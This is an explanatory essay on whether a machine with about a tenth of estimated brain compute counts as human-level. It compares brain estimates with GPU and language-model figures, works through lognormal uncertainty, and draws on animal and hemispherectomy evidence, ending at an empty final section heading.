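# Can a machine with a tenth of the brain's compute count as human-level? Order-of-magnitude uncertainty in AI timeline claims

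## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will do what people can do often start by comparing hardware. The forecaster estimates how much computing power is needed to match the human brain and compares that with what a given machine has. The machine's figure is fairly easy to find, but estimates for the brain differ by several factors of ten. The same machine can therefore appear roughly equal to a brain or far behind one, depending on which estimate the forecaster uses.

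A graphics card for video games illustrates the difficulty. NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 in 2022 and lists its peak speed as 82.6 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or about 8.3×10¹³. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks 10¹⁴ operations a second is a conservative upper limit on what a human-level system would need. The card reaches 83% of that limit, which most people would call equal. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a central figure of 10¹⁵, about twelve times the card's speed. Both estimates start from the number of signals that pass between brain cells each second, but Byrnes assumes that reproducing each signal takes fewer operations.

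Suppose a reader of Byrnes says that a gaming card is human-level, and a reader of Carlsmith says that it is nowhere near. Neither reader has justified their claim. To work out what each could justifiably say, we need a few units, a way to state uncertainty in factors of ten, and a distinction between three claims that sound alike.

### Units and scales

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. The two differ as distance differs from speed. At its peak rate of 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, the card performs about 7×10¹⁸ FLOP in a day and 2.6×10²¹ in a year. "Compute" is the general word for the amount of calculation a system performs or can perform.

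Figures of this size are easiest to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred. A logarithmic scale places each number at its logarithm, the power to which ten is raised to get that number. On this scale, Byrnes's limit is at 14, Carlsmith's central figure is at 15, and the card is at 13.9. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars and performs about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is at 17.6. Equal distances on the scale represent equal ratios, so the gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ is as long as the gap between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, although the second gap is a hundred times larger in FLOP/s.

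Runtime compute is the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system by machine learning. It is usually far larger, because training a system means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a projected training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP as 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. That puts GPT-4's training at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the graphics card about 7,600 years running continuously at peak speed.

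Byrnes's 10¹⁴ and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ are both runtime figures. They help us judge whether the card could run an existing human-level system, but not whether anyone could afford to make one.

### Stating an uncertain figure

Both numbers are estimates, so each needs a statement of how far off it might be. An uncertain quantity is equally likely to be above or below its median, which is also called its 50th percentile. Similarly, it has a 5% chance of being below its 5th percentile and a 95% chance of being below its 95th.

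The natural distribution for estimates of the brain's compute is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This is because people make these estimates by multiplying several rough numbers, such as the number of connections, the signals per second and the operations per signal. Each number may be off by some factor, and these errors multiply too. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve. The spread is the standard deviation of that curve, measured in orders of magnitude.

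Take a compute requirement with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a spread of one order of magnitude. The spread is invented for the sake of easy arithmetic. The logarithm then has its centre at 15 and a standard deviation of 1, and the percentiles follow from the ordinary bell curve:

| Percentile | Logarithm | Compute requirement (FLOP/s) | What the card has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 13.4 | 2.3×10¹³ | 3.7 times the requirement |
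| 16th | 14 | 10¹⁴ | 83% of it |
| 50th | 15 | 10¹⁵ | a twelfth |
| 84th | 16 | 10¹⁶ | 1/120 |
| 95th | 16.6 | 4.4×10¹⁶ | about 1/530 |

The card's speed falls at about the 14th percentile, so a person who held exactly these beliefs would give it roughly a one-in-seven chance of being fast enough. That person would find Byrnes's figure somewhat low but perfectly possible.

The ordinary average is a poor summary of this distribution. It is 1.4×10¹⁶, fourteen times the median, because a small share of very large values pulls it up. Two people who accept this distribution could therefore differ by more than Byrnes and Carlsmith do if one quotes the average and the other quotes the median.

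Real uncertainty about the brain is probably wider than a spread of one order of magnitude. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and regards 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as a plausible range for the estimates he gives most weight. He says only that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. The curve in the table would put that chance at about one in a billion, which is far more confidence than his evidence supports.

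### Three claims that sound alike

People who compare machines with brains may be saying any of these things:

- The machine has as much compute as a brain.
- The machine could match a brain, with the right software.
- The machine does match a brain.

The claim that a machine has as much compute as the brain is the hardest to make sense of, though it looks the most modest. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so there are none to count. Carlsmith explains the problem with a bridge. If the only bridge across a river is made of bricks, one can count them and conclude that this many bricks is enough for such a bridge, though a cleverer design might use fewer. If the bridge is steel, one cannot say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it without first saying what the comparison is for. He concludes that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" covers several different ideas, each with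 its own problems, and he does not try to estimate it.

He estimates an amount of compute that would be enough for any cognitive task the brain performs, given suitable software. This amount is the compute requirement, and it is part of the claim about what a machine *could* do. When someone says that a card is "equal to a brain", the most defensible reading is that the card meets an estimated compute requirement.

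A budget of this kind is better at showing that a machine is fast enough than at showing that it is too slow. Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a machine with less may also be fast enough, since the brain is only one example of a system that does these tasks, and nobody has shown that it uses the least compute. Carlsmith finds the arguments for budgets below his range more convincing than the arguments for budgets above it. Besides speed, a machine needs enough memory, and must move data in and out of it quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

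The claim that a machine *does* match a brain is about ability, and we can settle it by observing what the machine can do. The definitions of human-level AI below all describe abilities, and none includes a FLOP/s figure. In the plain sense, a human-level system can do the cognitive tasks people do about as well as they can. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a stricter standard called Exceptional AGI (artificial general intelligence), which requires a system to perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Byrnes has an even stricter standard in mind, an AI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

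Fugaku shows how much the claims can differ. In 2020 it already had about 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, and four times the top of his plausible range. By his estimates it very likely had the speed to match a person, but no software of that year came close to making it do so. Carlsmith himself says that even if his best guesses are right, that does not necessarily mean AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon, because someone still has to create and train it.

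The reader who trusts Byrnes can justifiably say that a graphics card of about this speed could probably run a human-level system, if somebody wrote the software and a few years of work went into making it efficient. That is only a possibility, but it would matter greatly to anyone who hopes to control AI by controlling large data centres. The reader who trusts Carlsmith can justifiably say that the card has a twelfth of the compute that is more likely than not enough. This reader can't say that the card is too slow, because Carlsmith's plausible range begins at 10¹³, well below the card's speed. The two readers are closer than they sound, because their central figures differ by a factor of ten, while Carlsmith's range alone covers a factor of ten thousand.

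### How brains came into AI forecasting

The comparison between machines and the brain is almost as old as AI research. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He said he had guessed so high because the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, but that he might have overestimated the cost, since electronic parts would run about a million times faster than a neuron.

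*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives a new date. Shah and colleagues report it as 1993, plus or minus ten years, and trace it to an estimate of about 10¹² neurons in the brain together with the steady shrinking of electronic components. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts for a history of AI predictions, gives 1994 with the same margin. The neuron count matters more than this one-year difference. Muehlhauser puts the true number at 86 billion, so the 1970 estimate was about twelve times too high, an error as large as the gap between the graphics card and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

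Sources also differ on what Good was predicting. Shah and colleagues describe a machine of roughly human ability, while Muehlhauser describes an "ultraintelligent" machine, which Good had defined in 1965 as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Good's forecast relied on better-organised components or a good understanding of language, as well as on hardware.

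The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison more explicit. He matched the retina against computer programs that did what he took to be the same visual work, scaled up to the whole brain by the volume of nerve tissue, and asked when hardware of that power would be cheap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, similarly extrapolated hardware trends and settled on 2029. Neither thought hardware would be enough by itself. Moravec's 1978 forecast depended on software development keeping pace, and Kurzweil believed that the understanding needed for the software was growing exponentially. The argument needs these premises to get from "could match" to "does match", and most of the doubt is about them.

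The method lasted because it joins one of the steadiest trends in technology, the falling price of computation, to a target that seems fixed but is only loosely known. Later forecasters, most notably Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in 2020, also used brain estimates to work out training compute. Their forecasts therefore covered part of what it takes to create the software, but they inherited the uncertainty in the brain estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that modest changes to the inputs of such models can move the forecast date by decades.

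### The steps of a sound claim

Anyone who wants to get from a machine's speed to a statement about human-level AI, or to a timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability), has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Start from a range for the compute requirement, such as Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with its central figure of 10¹⁵, and say what the requirement is for.
2. Measure the machine in the same units, at the speed it would reach on the work in question. The 8.3×10¹³ for the graphics card is a peak.
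3. Decide what a shortfall means. A machine with a tenth of the requirement might do the same work ten times more slowly, or might be unable to do it at all.
4. Turn the gap into years, using the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve.
5. Combine the uncertain figures, so that the doubt about each one carries through to the answer.
6. Find the value at which the conclusion stops holding, and ask how likely it is that the truth lies on the right side of it. For the card to have the speed it needs, the requirement must be 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s or less.
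7. Report the range along with the conclusion, and say whether the claim is about compute, about what the machine could do, or about what it does.

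## Measuring the machine on the same scale

The 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for the graphics card is a theoretical peak calculated from the card's specifications. The card has 16,384 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At its boost speed of 2.52 billion ticks per second, the card can do 82.6 trillion operations per second. Real programs fall short of this because they don't keep every unit busy on every tick.

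Anyone who compares the card with a brain also has to decide which number format to use, whether to count the whole machine or one running program, and whether to compare speeds, totals or sizes. Several of these choices change the machine's figure by a factor of ten or more, as much as the gap between Byrnes and Carlsmith.

### Number formats and achieved speed

The 8.3×10¹³ applies to numbers stored in 32 bits, which carry about seven decimal digits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so the card has special units that handle them faster. They suit neural networks, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) rarely need seven digits. NVIDIA's peak figures for the same card are:

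| Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Compared with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3×10¹³ | a twelfth |
| 16-bit | 1.7×10¹⁴ to 3.3×10¹⁴ | a sixth to a third |
| 8-bit | 6.6×10¹⁴ | two thirds |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 1.3 times |

The card's figure in the bottom row is sixteen times the one in the top row, which is enough to close the tenfold gap. The bottom row is hard to defend for general use because it counts multiplications by zero that the card skips. It applies only to networks whose makers have set half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern.

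The 8-bit row is easier to justify. The strength of a connection between brain cells seems to hold only about five bits of information, and AI systems also work with low-precision numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, published with the company's 2026 model of the same name, reports 4 bits for the parameters and 8 for the values that pass through the network. A forecaster could reasonably use 6.6×10¹⁴ for the card, provided the brain estimate doesn't assume more precise arithmetic. The choice of precision matters even more on other hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that switching from 32-bit to specialised 16-bit arithmetic increases performance roughly tenfold.

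The card can run far below any of these peaks. Suppose it runs a language model that is writing a single text. For each word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one), the card must fetch every parameter from memory and do about two operations with it. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, so the card does about one operation per byte fetched. Its memory delivers 1,008 gigabytes a second, which limits the card to about 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of its 16-bit peak.

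The card can recover most of the loss by working on many texts at once, because it can then use each parameter it fetches for all of them. It needs about 160 texts to reach the lower of the two 16-bit peaks. The peak is therefore a fair figure for a card that processes many texts at once, but it overstates the compute a card uses when it processes one text at a time.

This problem has grown over time. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) finds that peak speeds rose 60,000-fold in twenty years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rose only 100-fold. Epoch AI finds a smaller gap, with peak speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, twenty years would multiply speed by about 400 and bandwidth by about 30. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that peak speed rose sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold between NVIDIA's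 A100 data-centre chip and the later B200. Tracking machines by peak speed therefore overstates how fast they are gaining on the brain at any task that depends on memory.

### GPT-3 and the supposed coincidence

Someone on an AI forum asked whether it was a coincidence that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the human brain both use about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The GPT-3 figure came from mixing up units, and the brain figure was the lowest in a published list of estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail.

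It apparently comes from the data behind *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). The *AI and Memory Wall* table gives 7.4×10¹⁴ FLOP for one pass of GPT-3 over 2,048 word-pieces. That is a total, and it says nothing about speed until someone decides how long the pass should take. The rate takes three steps to work out:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and each costs one multiplication and one addition per word-piece. That makes 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP per word-piece. (Dividing the table's total by 2,048 gives 3.6×10¹¹, so the rule of two operations per parameter holds up well.)
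2. People speak at three or four word-pieces a second. Ten a second is a generous pace for a comparison with a person.
3. At that pace GPT-3 uses 3.5×10¹² FLOP/s.

This is nearly 300 times less than the post's figure. A commenter who assumed four operations per parameter and one word-piece a second got about 10¹², three or four times lower still. By either estimate, GPT-3 uses far less compute than a brain that needs 10¹⁵.

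The post also gave GPT-3 an upper figure of 10³⁰ FLOP/s, for training it from scratch in one second. Training took about 3.1×10²³ FLOP in total, so doing it in one second would take about 3.1×10²³ FLOP/s. The higher figure seems to come from treating that total as a per-second rate sustained for months, then fitting all that computation into one second, which adds about seven orders of magnitude.

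The post described the two kinds of intelligence as sharing a relatively narrow range, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. Two figures within that range can differ by a factor of a million billion. Another commenter objected that fifteen orders of magnitude is not narrow, since the speed of light is within eight orders of magnitude of a car's. The post's own list of brain estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³, and the "narrow" range covers more than half of those orders of magnitude.

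Even with the corrections, we can make the weaker claim that GPT-3 was one of the first programs with a broad, somewhat human-like range of abilities, and that its compute was within two or three orders of magnitude of common estimates for the brain. The commenter who got 10¹² thought this unsurprising, and expected abilities to keep improving as models approached the brain's level of compute. That view is reasonable, but it assumes that GPT-3 used less compute than the brain.

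Comparing the total compute used for training and learning gives a different answer. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years performs about 9.5×10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's training took about a third of that, whereas its runtime compute is only 1/300 of the brain's. GPT-4's training took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times the brain's thirty-year total. Both comparisons are legitimate as long as they compare rates with rates and totals with totals. But the thirty-year total is a questionable standard for training because it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain.

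### Parameters and synapses

Some people avoid the question of speed by comparing the machine's size with the brain's. A parameter in a neural network usually sets the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons, so its nearest counterpart in the brain is a synapse, the junction where one cell signals to another.

One comparison, which began as a joke, uses a unit called the "beepower", equal to a billion parameters. The part of a honeybee's brain that most resembles our cortex has about 140,000 neurons with perhaps 7,000 synapses each, or about a billion synapses in total. GPT-3 comes to 175 bees, or about one hedgehog. The human neocortex, with some 140 trillion synapses, comes to 140,000 bees, 800 times as many as GPT-3. That ratio is roughly similar to the runtime gap of 300, though nobody has shown that a parameter and a synapse do equal work.

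It may be unfair to compare a language model with the whole cortex, since most of the cortex does other things. A 2022 estimate therefore divided the brain by function. It started with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 16 trillion connections. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best known for language, take up at most around 6% of the cortex and were estimated to have 400 to 700 billion connections. PaLM, one of Google's leading language models at the time, had 540 billion parameters, so by this measure it was about the same size as the brain's language areas.

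In the same estimate, the whole brain is equivalent to 10 to 30 trillion parameters, which is 19 to 56 times PaLM's size. A writer can therefore make PaLM seem human-sized or tiny by choosing whether to compare it with the language areas or the whole brain.

The parity also depends on assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron. Published figures for the main type of cortical neuron range from 1,000 to 10,000, and the estimate used the low end because other types probably have fewer. At 10,000, the language areas would have 4 to 7 trillion connections, and PaLM would again be about a tenth of their size.

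Applying the method to hearing gives a reason to doubt it. By this method, the auditory cortex has 700 billion to a trillion connections. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has fewer than two billion parameters and transcribes speech about as well as people do. Perhaps the auditory cortex does much more than transcription, or perhaps a parameter can do the work of hundreds of synapses. Either explanation would cast doubt on the result for language too. Broca's area also helps control the muscles of speech, and people use much of the rest of the brain to work out something sensible to say.

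A small network trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly, and language models are trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. A parameter count is therefore not enough to determine how a model compares with a brain. If a forecaster uses one anyway, it is safer to choose the part of the brain for comparison based on the task, before looking at the model's size.

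### Moving signals and holding them

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around, rather than how fast they do arithmetic. It measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the test, a computer builds a huge random network of points and links, picks 64 starting points, and follows the links outwards from each. The score is the number of links it follows per second.

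A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts estimated its score by multiplying the brain's 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gives 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴. Sequoia, the top supercomputer in the 2014 rankings, scored 2.3×10¹³, which is between 1.3 times and 1/28 of the brain's estimated score.

This measure is attractive because it avoids the question of how many FLOP each signal is worth, on which Byrnes and Carlsmith disagree. But it requires other assumptions. AI Impacts assumes that a signal between neurons carries no more information than one followed link does, and ignores communication inside cells. It also has to treat the two networks as comparable, even though a point in the test has 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand.

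By a rough estimate, the graphics card falls far short of the brain in signals per second. If it had to fetch just one byte from memory for every signal, its 1,008 gigabytes a second would allow about 10¹² signals a second. That is between 1/18 and 1/640 of the brain's rate, across AI Impacts' range, even though the card reaches 83% of Byrnes's limit on arithmetic. The estimate applies to a program that copies the brain's traffic signal by signal. A program that does more work with each byte it fetches would be less limited by memory speed.

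The card falls even further short on memory capacity. It has 24 gigabytes, while the brain's connections, at one byte per synapse, would fill 180 to 320 terabytes, or 7,500 to 13,000 such cards. When a program doesn't fit in memory, the card has to keep loading pieces of it from elsewhere, over links much slower than its own memory. How much this matters depends on whether human-level software needs anything like one stored number per synapse, which nobody knows.

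### A current model on the same card

Moonshot AI published the parameters of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so anyone can repeat the GPT-3 calculation for a current system. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Most layers in its "mixture of experts" design contain many alternative blocks, and the model selects a few for each word-piece. Moonshot AI lists 896 blocks for the earlier K3, which is the same size and selects 16 of them.

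Two operations for each of the 104 billion active parameters come to 2.1×10¹¹ FLOP per word-piece, or 2.1×10¹² FLOP/s at ten word-pieces a second. Using the total of 2.8 trillion parameters would give a figure 27 times too high. The actual compute is somewhat above 2.1×10¹² FLOP/s, because counting two operations per parameter leaves out the work of relating each word-piece to the text before it, which grows as documents get longer.

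By this measure, K3.1 Pro uses 60% as much runtime compute as GPT-3, yet it is much more capable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives it 65.7%, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Runtime compute is evidently a poor guide to ability when software is changing this fast. The result also lends some support to the view that Carlsmith's figures are too high, since K3.1 Pro's 2.1×10¹² is below the 10¹³ at the bottom of his plausible range.

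The support is limited because ten word-pieces a second was an assumption about talking, and K3.1 Pro's predecessor writes long stretches of reasoning before it answers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists 62 word-pieces a second for K3. At that speed, K3.1 Pro would use 1.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. A better comparison would give a person and the model the same task and set the word-pieces per second so that they finish together. The answer would vary a good deal by task.

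The graphics card has arithmetic to spare for this model. It fails on memory:

| Limit | What the card has | What K3.1 Pro needs at ten word-pieces a second | Card compared with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (32-bit peak) | 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s | 2.1×10¹² FLOP/s | 40 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 520 GB/s | 1.9 times |
| Memory capacity | 24 GB | 1,400 GB | 1/58 |

The last two rows assume 4 bits per parameter. This slightly favors the card, since real files carry some extra data. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's files as 1.56 terabytes.

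Holding the model would take 59 of these cards, with a combined peak of 4.9×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly five times Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. One copy of the model, writing ten word-pieces a second, uses about a 480th of that central figure. Someone could quote either number as "the compute of the machine that runs Kimi", yet they differ by a factor of 2,300, because the cards can do enough arithmetic for a great many conversations at once. The ambiguity is worse for a whole supercomputer. Fugaku's speed, 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, would cover the arithmetic for about 190,000 copies of K3.1 Pro.

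Memory may limit a single graphics card more than speed does. The card can hold 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Calling the card human-level means assuming that human-level software could be that small, or that it could run well with most of it stored off the card.

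## Deciding whether a tenfold shortfall counts as human-level

The graphics card has about a twelfth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. This section rounds that up to a tenth and considers a machine with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and enough memory for any software it has to run. Someone who calls this machine roughly equal to a brain might mean that the gap is too small to measure, that it barely reduces the machine's ability, that it only makes the machine slow, or that good software could make up for it. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal. Another approach is to set the brain estimate aside and look at what AI systems can do.

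### Is the gap larger than the error?

A bathroom scale that may be off by 20 kilograms can't show that one person weighs 10 kilograms more than another, or that the two weigh the same. Showing that they weigh the same would require a scale accurate enough to rule out the differences that matter.

The brain estimate is a scale of this kind. If it may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, nobody has established that a machine at a tenth of the median falls short. The lognormal distribution gives the odds. The machine has enough compute if the true requirement is at most a tenth of the median, which is one order of magnitude below the centre of the bell curve. With a spread of *s* orders of magnitude, that point lies 1/*s* standard deviations below the centre. The chance that the machine is fast enough is therefore Φ(−1/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard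 deviations from its middle. The same formula works for other machines:

| Machine's compute compared with the median | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1 | Spread of 2 | Spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 98% | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth | 2% | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| A thousandth | about 0 | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |

If a machine has a tenth of the brain's estimated speed, the chance that it is at least as fast as the brain nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, when the spread of the estimate goes from one order of magnitude to two. A wider spread moves probability from the centre towards both ends, so more of it falls below the machine's speed. The chance rises only because the forecaster has become less sure, without learning anything about the machine or the brain.

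The other rows show why this doesn't support calling the machine equal. Greater uncertainty raises the chance for a machine with a thousandth of the median by an even larger factor, and lowers it for a machine with ten times the median. As the spread grows, every entry approaches 50%, so a forecaster who knew nothing would give even a pocket calculator a nearly 50% chance. The chance that our machine is at least a hundredfold short also rises from 16% to 31%.

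A person who becomes less certain about the requirement should think it more likely that the machine has enough compute, but less likely that its compute is roughly equal to the brain's. Suppose "roughly equal" means that the requirement is within a factor of about three of the machine's speed, above or below. The chance of that is 24% with a spread of one order of magnitude and 17% with a spread of two.

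Carlsmith gives odds for one kind of software, a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse, each doing roughly what its biological counterpart does. He puts about 15% on such a model needing less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% on 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, 30% on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, 20% on 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, and 5% on more than that. If the second band divides evenly on a logarithmic scale, there is a 30% chance that 10¹⁴ is enough, about what a spread of two orders of magnitude would give. But the same odds put 25% on requirements above 10¹⁷, which would make a 10¹⁴ FLOP/s machine more than a thousand times too slow, so anyone who quotes the 30% should mention the 25% as well. Carlsmith says the odds were still shifting late in his project, so the difference between 30% and 25% means little.

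### Does a tenth of the hardware lose much ability?

One way to judge a tenfold difference is to compare the brains of different animals. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives humans at least 87 billion neurons and macaques 6.4 billion, about a fourteenth as many. If every neuron takes the same compute to reproduce, an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain implies about 7×10¹³ for a macaque's. The graphics card, at 8.3×10¹³, would then have slightly more compute than a macaque's brain.

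This gap is well outside the measurement error, though the human count is less certain than its fame suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced the usual figure of 86 billion neurons to only four brains, all male. They give a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the male average. A later study used the same technique on five women's brains and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Even at 61 billion, people would have more than nine times as many neurons as macaques.

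Neuron count is a poor measure of a brain's hardware, which weakens the comparison with macaques. Macaques don't talk, write or do science, so a tenfold shortfall would be enormous if they showed what a tenth of the human hardware can do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Of these, 251 billion are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain.

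Counting only cortical neurons removes the elephant's advantage, but the counts are still hard to match to ability. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* gives the rhesus monkey, a kind of macaque, 1.7 billion cortical neurons, about a tenth of the human 16 billion. The giraffe has the same number. The gorilla has an estimated 8.9 billion, more than half the human number. A machine with more than half of a brain's compute would count as "roughly equal" in almost any forecast, yet a gorilla can't learn most of what children learn at school. Either a factor of two matters a great deal, or something other than the number of neurons explains the difference.

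Neuroscientists disagree about whether the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain or is also organized differently. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* argues that it follows the same rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for how many neurons it has. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* likewise reports the view that our abilities may simply reflect having the largest total number of neurons, about three times that of gorillas and orangutans. By contrast, *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?* points out that our neocortex is 35% larger than predicted for a primate with a brain of our size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up 28.5% of the neocortex in humans and 11.3% in macaques. The growth was also uneven. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, Broca's area is six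 times as large in humans as its counterpart in chimpanzees, while the primary visual area is about the same size in both.

If size explains most of the difference between humans and macaques, a machine with a tenth of the brain's compute would lack nearly everything distinctively human. If organisation explains much of it, then part of what macaques lack is more like software, and a machine with a macaque's compute but a human-like design might do far better than a macaque. Nobody can test this directly, because no animal has a macaque's number of neurons arranged in the human way. The comparison is even harder to interpret because people also have language and can learn from thousands of years of other people's discoveries.

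#### People with one hemisphere

Some people live with much less brain than usual, though what remains still has a human design. When severe epilepsy comes from one side of the brain and drugs don't help, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect that hemisphere. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 people who had such an operation. In some of them, the remaining hemisphere had apparently kept language at the expense of other skills, which is called crowding. People in this group typically scored 85.5 on verbal IQ and 64.5 on non-verbal IQ, where the population average is 100. The others typically scored 71.5 and 73.5. Individual scores ranged from 45 to 110.

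Half a cortex is thus enough for speech and much of ordinary thought, with a noticeable loss. Crowding looks like the result of two functions competing for too little hardware. But the patients had lived with epilepsy for a median of nine years before surgery, so the missing hemisphere can't fully explain their low scores. The study may also understate the loss, because nine more patients couldn't complete the brain scans and dropped out, and they may well have been more impaired.

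Other groups did better. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* reports a mean IQ of 94 for three adults without a working right hemisphere, against 99 for four healthy adults. All of them had finished high school, but three patients can't settle much. Larger studies compare patients before and after surgery. *Hemihydranencephaly*, about people who have lacked a hemisphere since before birth, cites a series of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis*, on a disease that inflames one side of the brain, cites a 2024 study in which 64% of 44 patients kept stable cognitive function. Both results are weaker than they look, because a hemisphere that was causing constant seizures may have contributed little before surgery.

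Losing one hemisphere reduces the brain by only a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Reaching a tenth would take more than three halvings. The nearest natural case is a person born without a cerebellum, who lacks about 80% of the usual neurons. Carlsmith notes reports of such people with only mild effects on intelligence, though others are badly impaired. Omitting the cerebellum would probably reduce compute less than fivefold, because it has only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and most of its neurons have few connections. Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain could cut compute tenfold if the machine still has to do everything a person can.

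#### What ten times more compute does for AI

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers can build the same design at several sizes. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word-piece, is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, an 11% reduction.

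That sounds small, but small improvements in loss can go with large ones in ability. GPT-4's training took about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3's. The formula predicts a loss only 19% lower, and GPT-4 was a far more useful system. (Some of that came from better methods, so the formula is only a rough guide to what the extra compute did.)

Our machine's shortfall is in runtime compute, which is more serious than a tenfold shortfall in training compute. A developer who wants the best model for the money normally increases the model's size and the amount of training text together. Runtime compute grows with model size, while training compute grows with model size multiplied by the amount of text. A model that uses ten times the runtime compute therefore normally takes about a hundred times the training compute, a somewhat bigger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With equally good software,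 a machine limited to a tenth of the runtime compute would run something like the previous generation of model.

Two systems rarely have equally good software, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 60% of GPT-3's runtime compute at the same writing speed and is much more capable, so six years of better methods have more than made up for a step of this size. A tenfold shortfall matters a lot between two systems of the same design, but it can mean very little between systems with very different designs, such as a brain and a graphics card.

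### A slower mind instead of a smaller one

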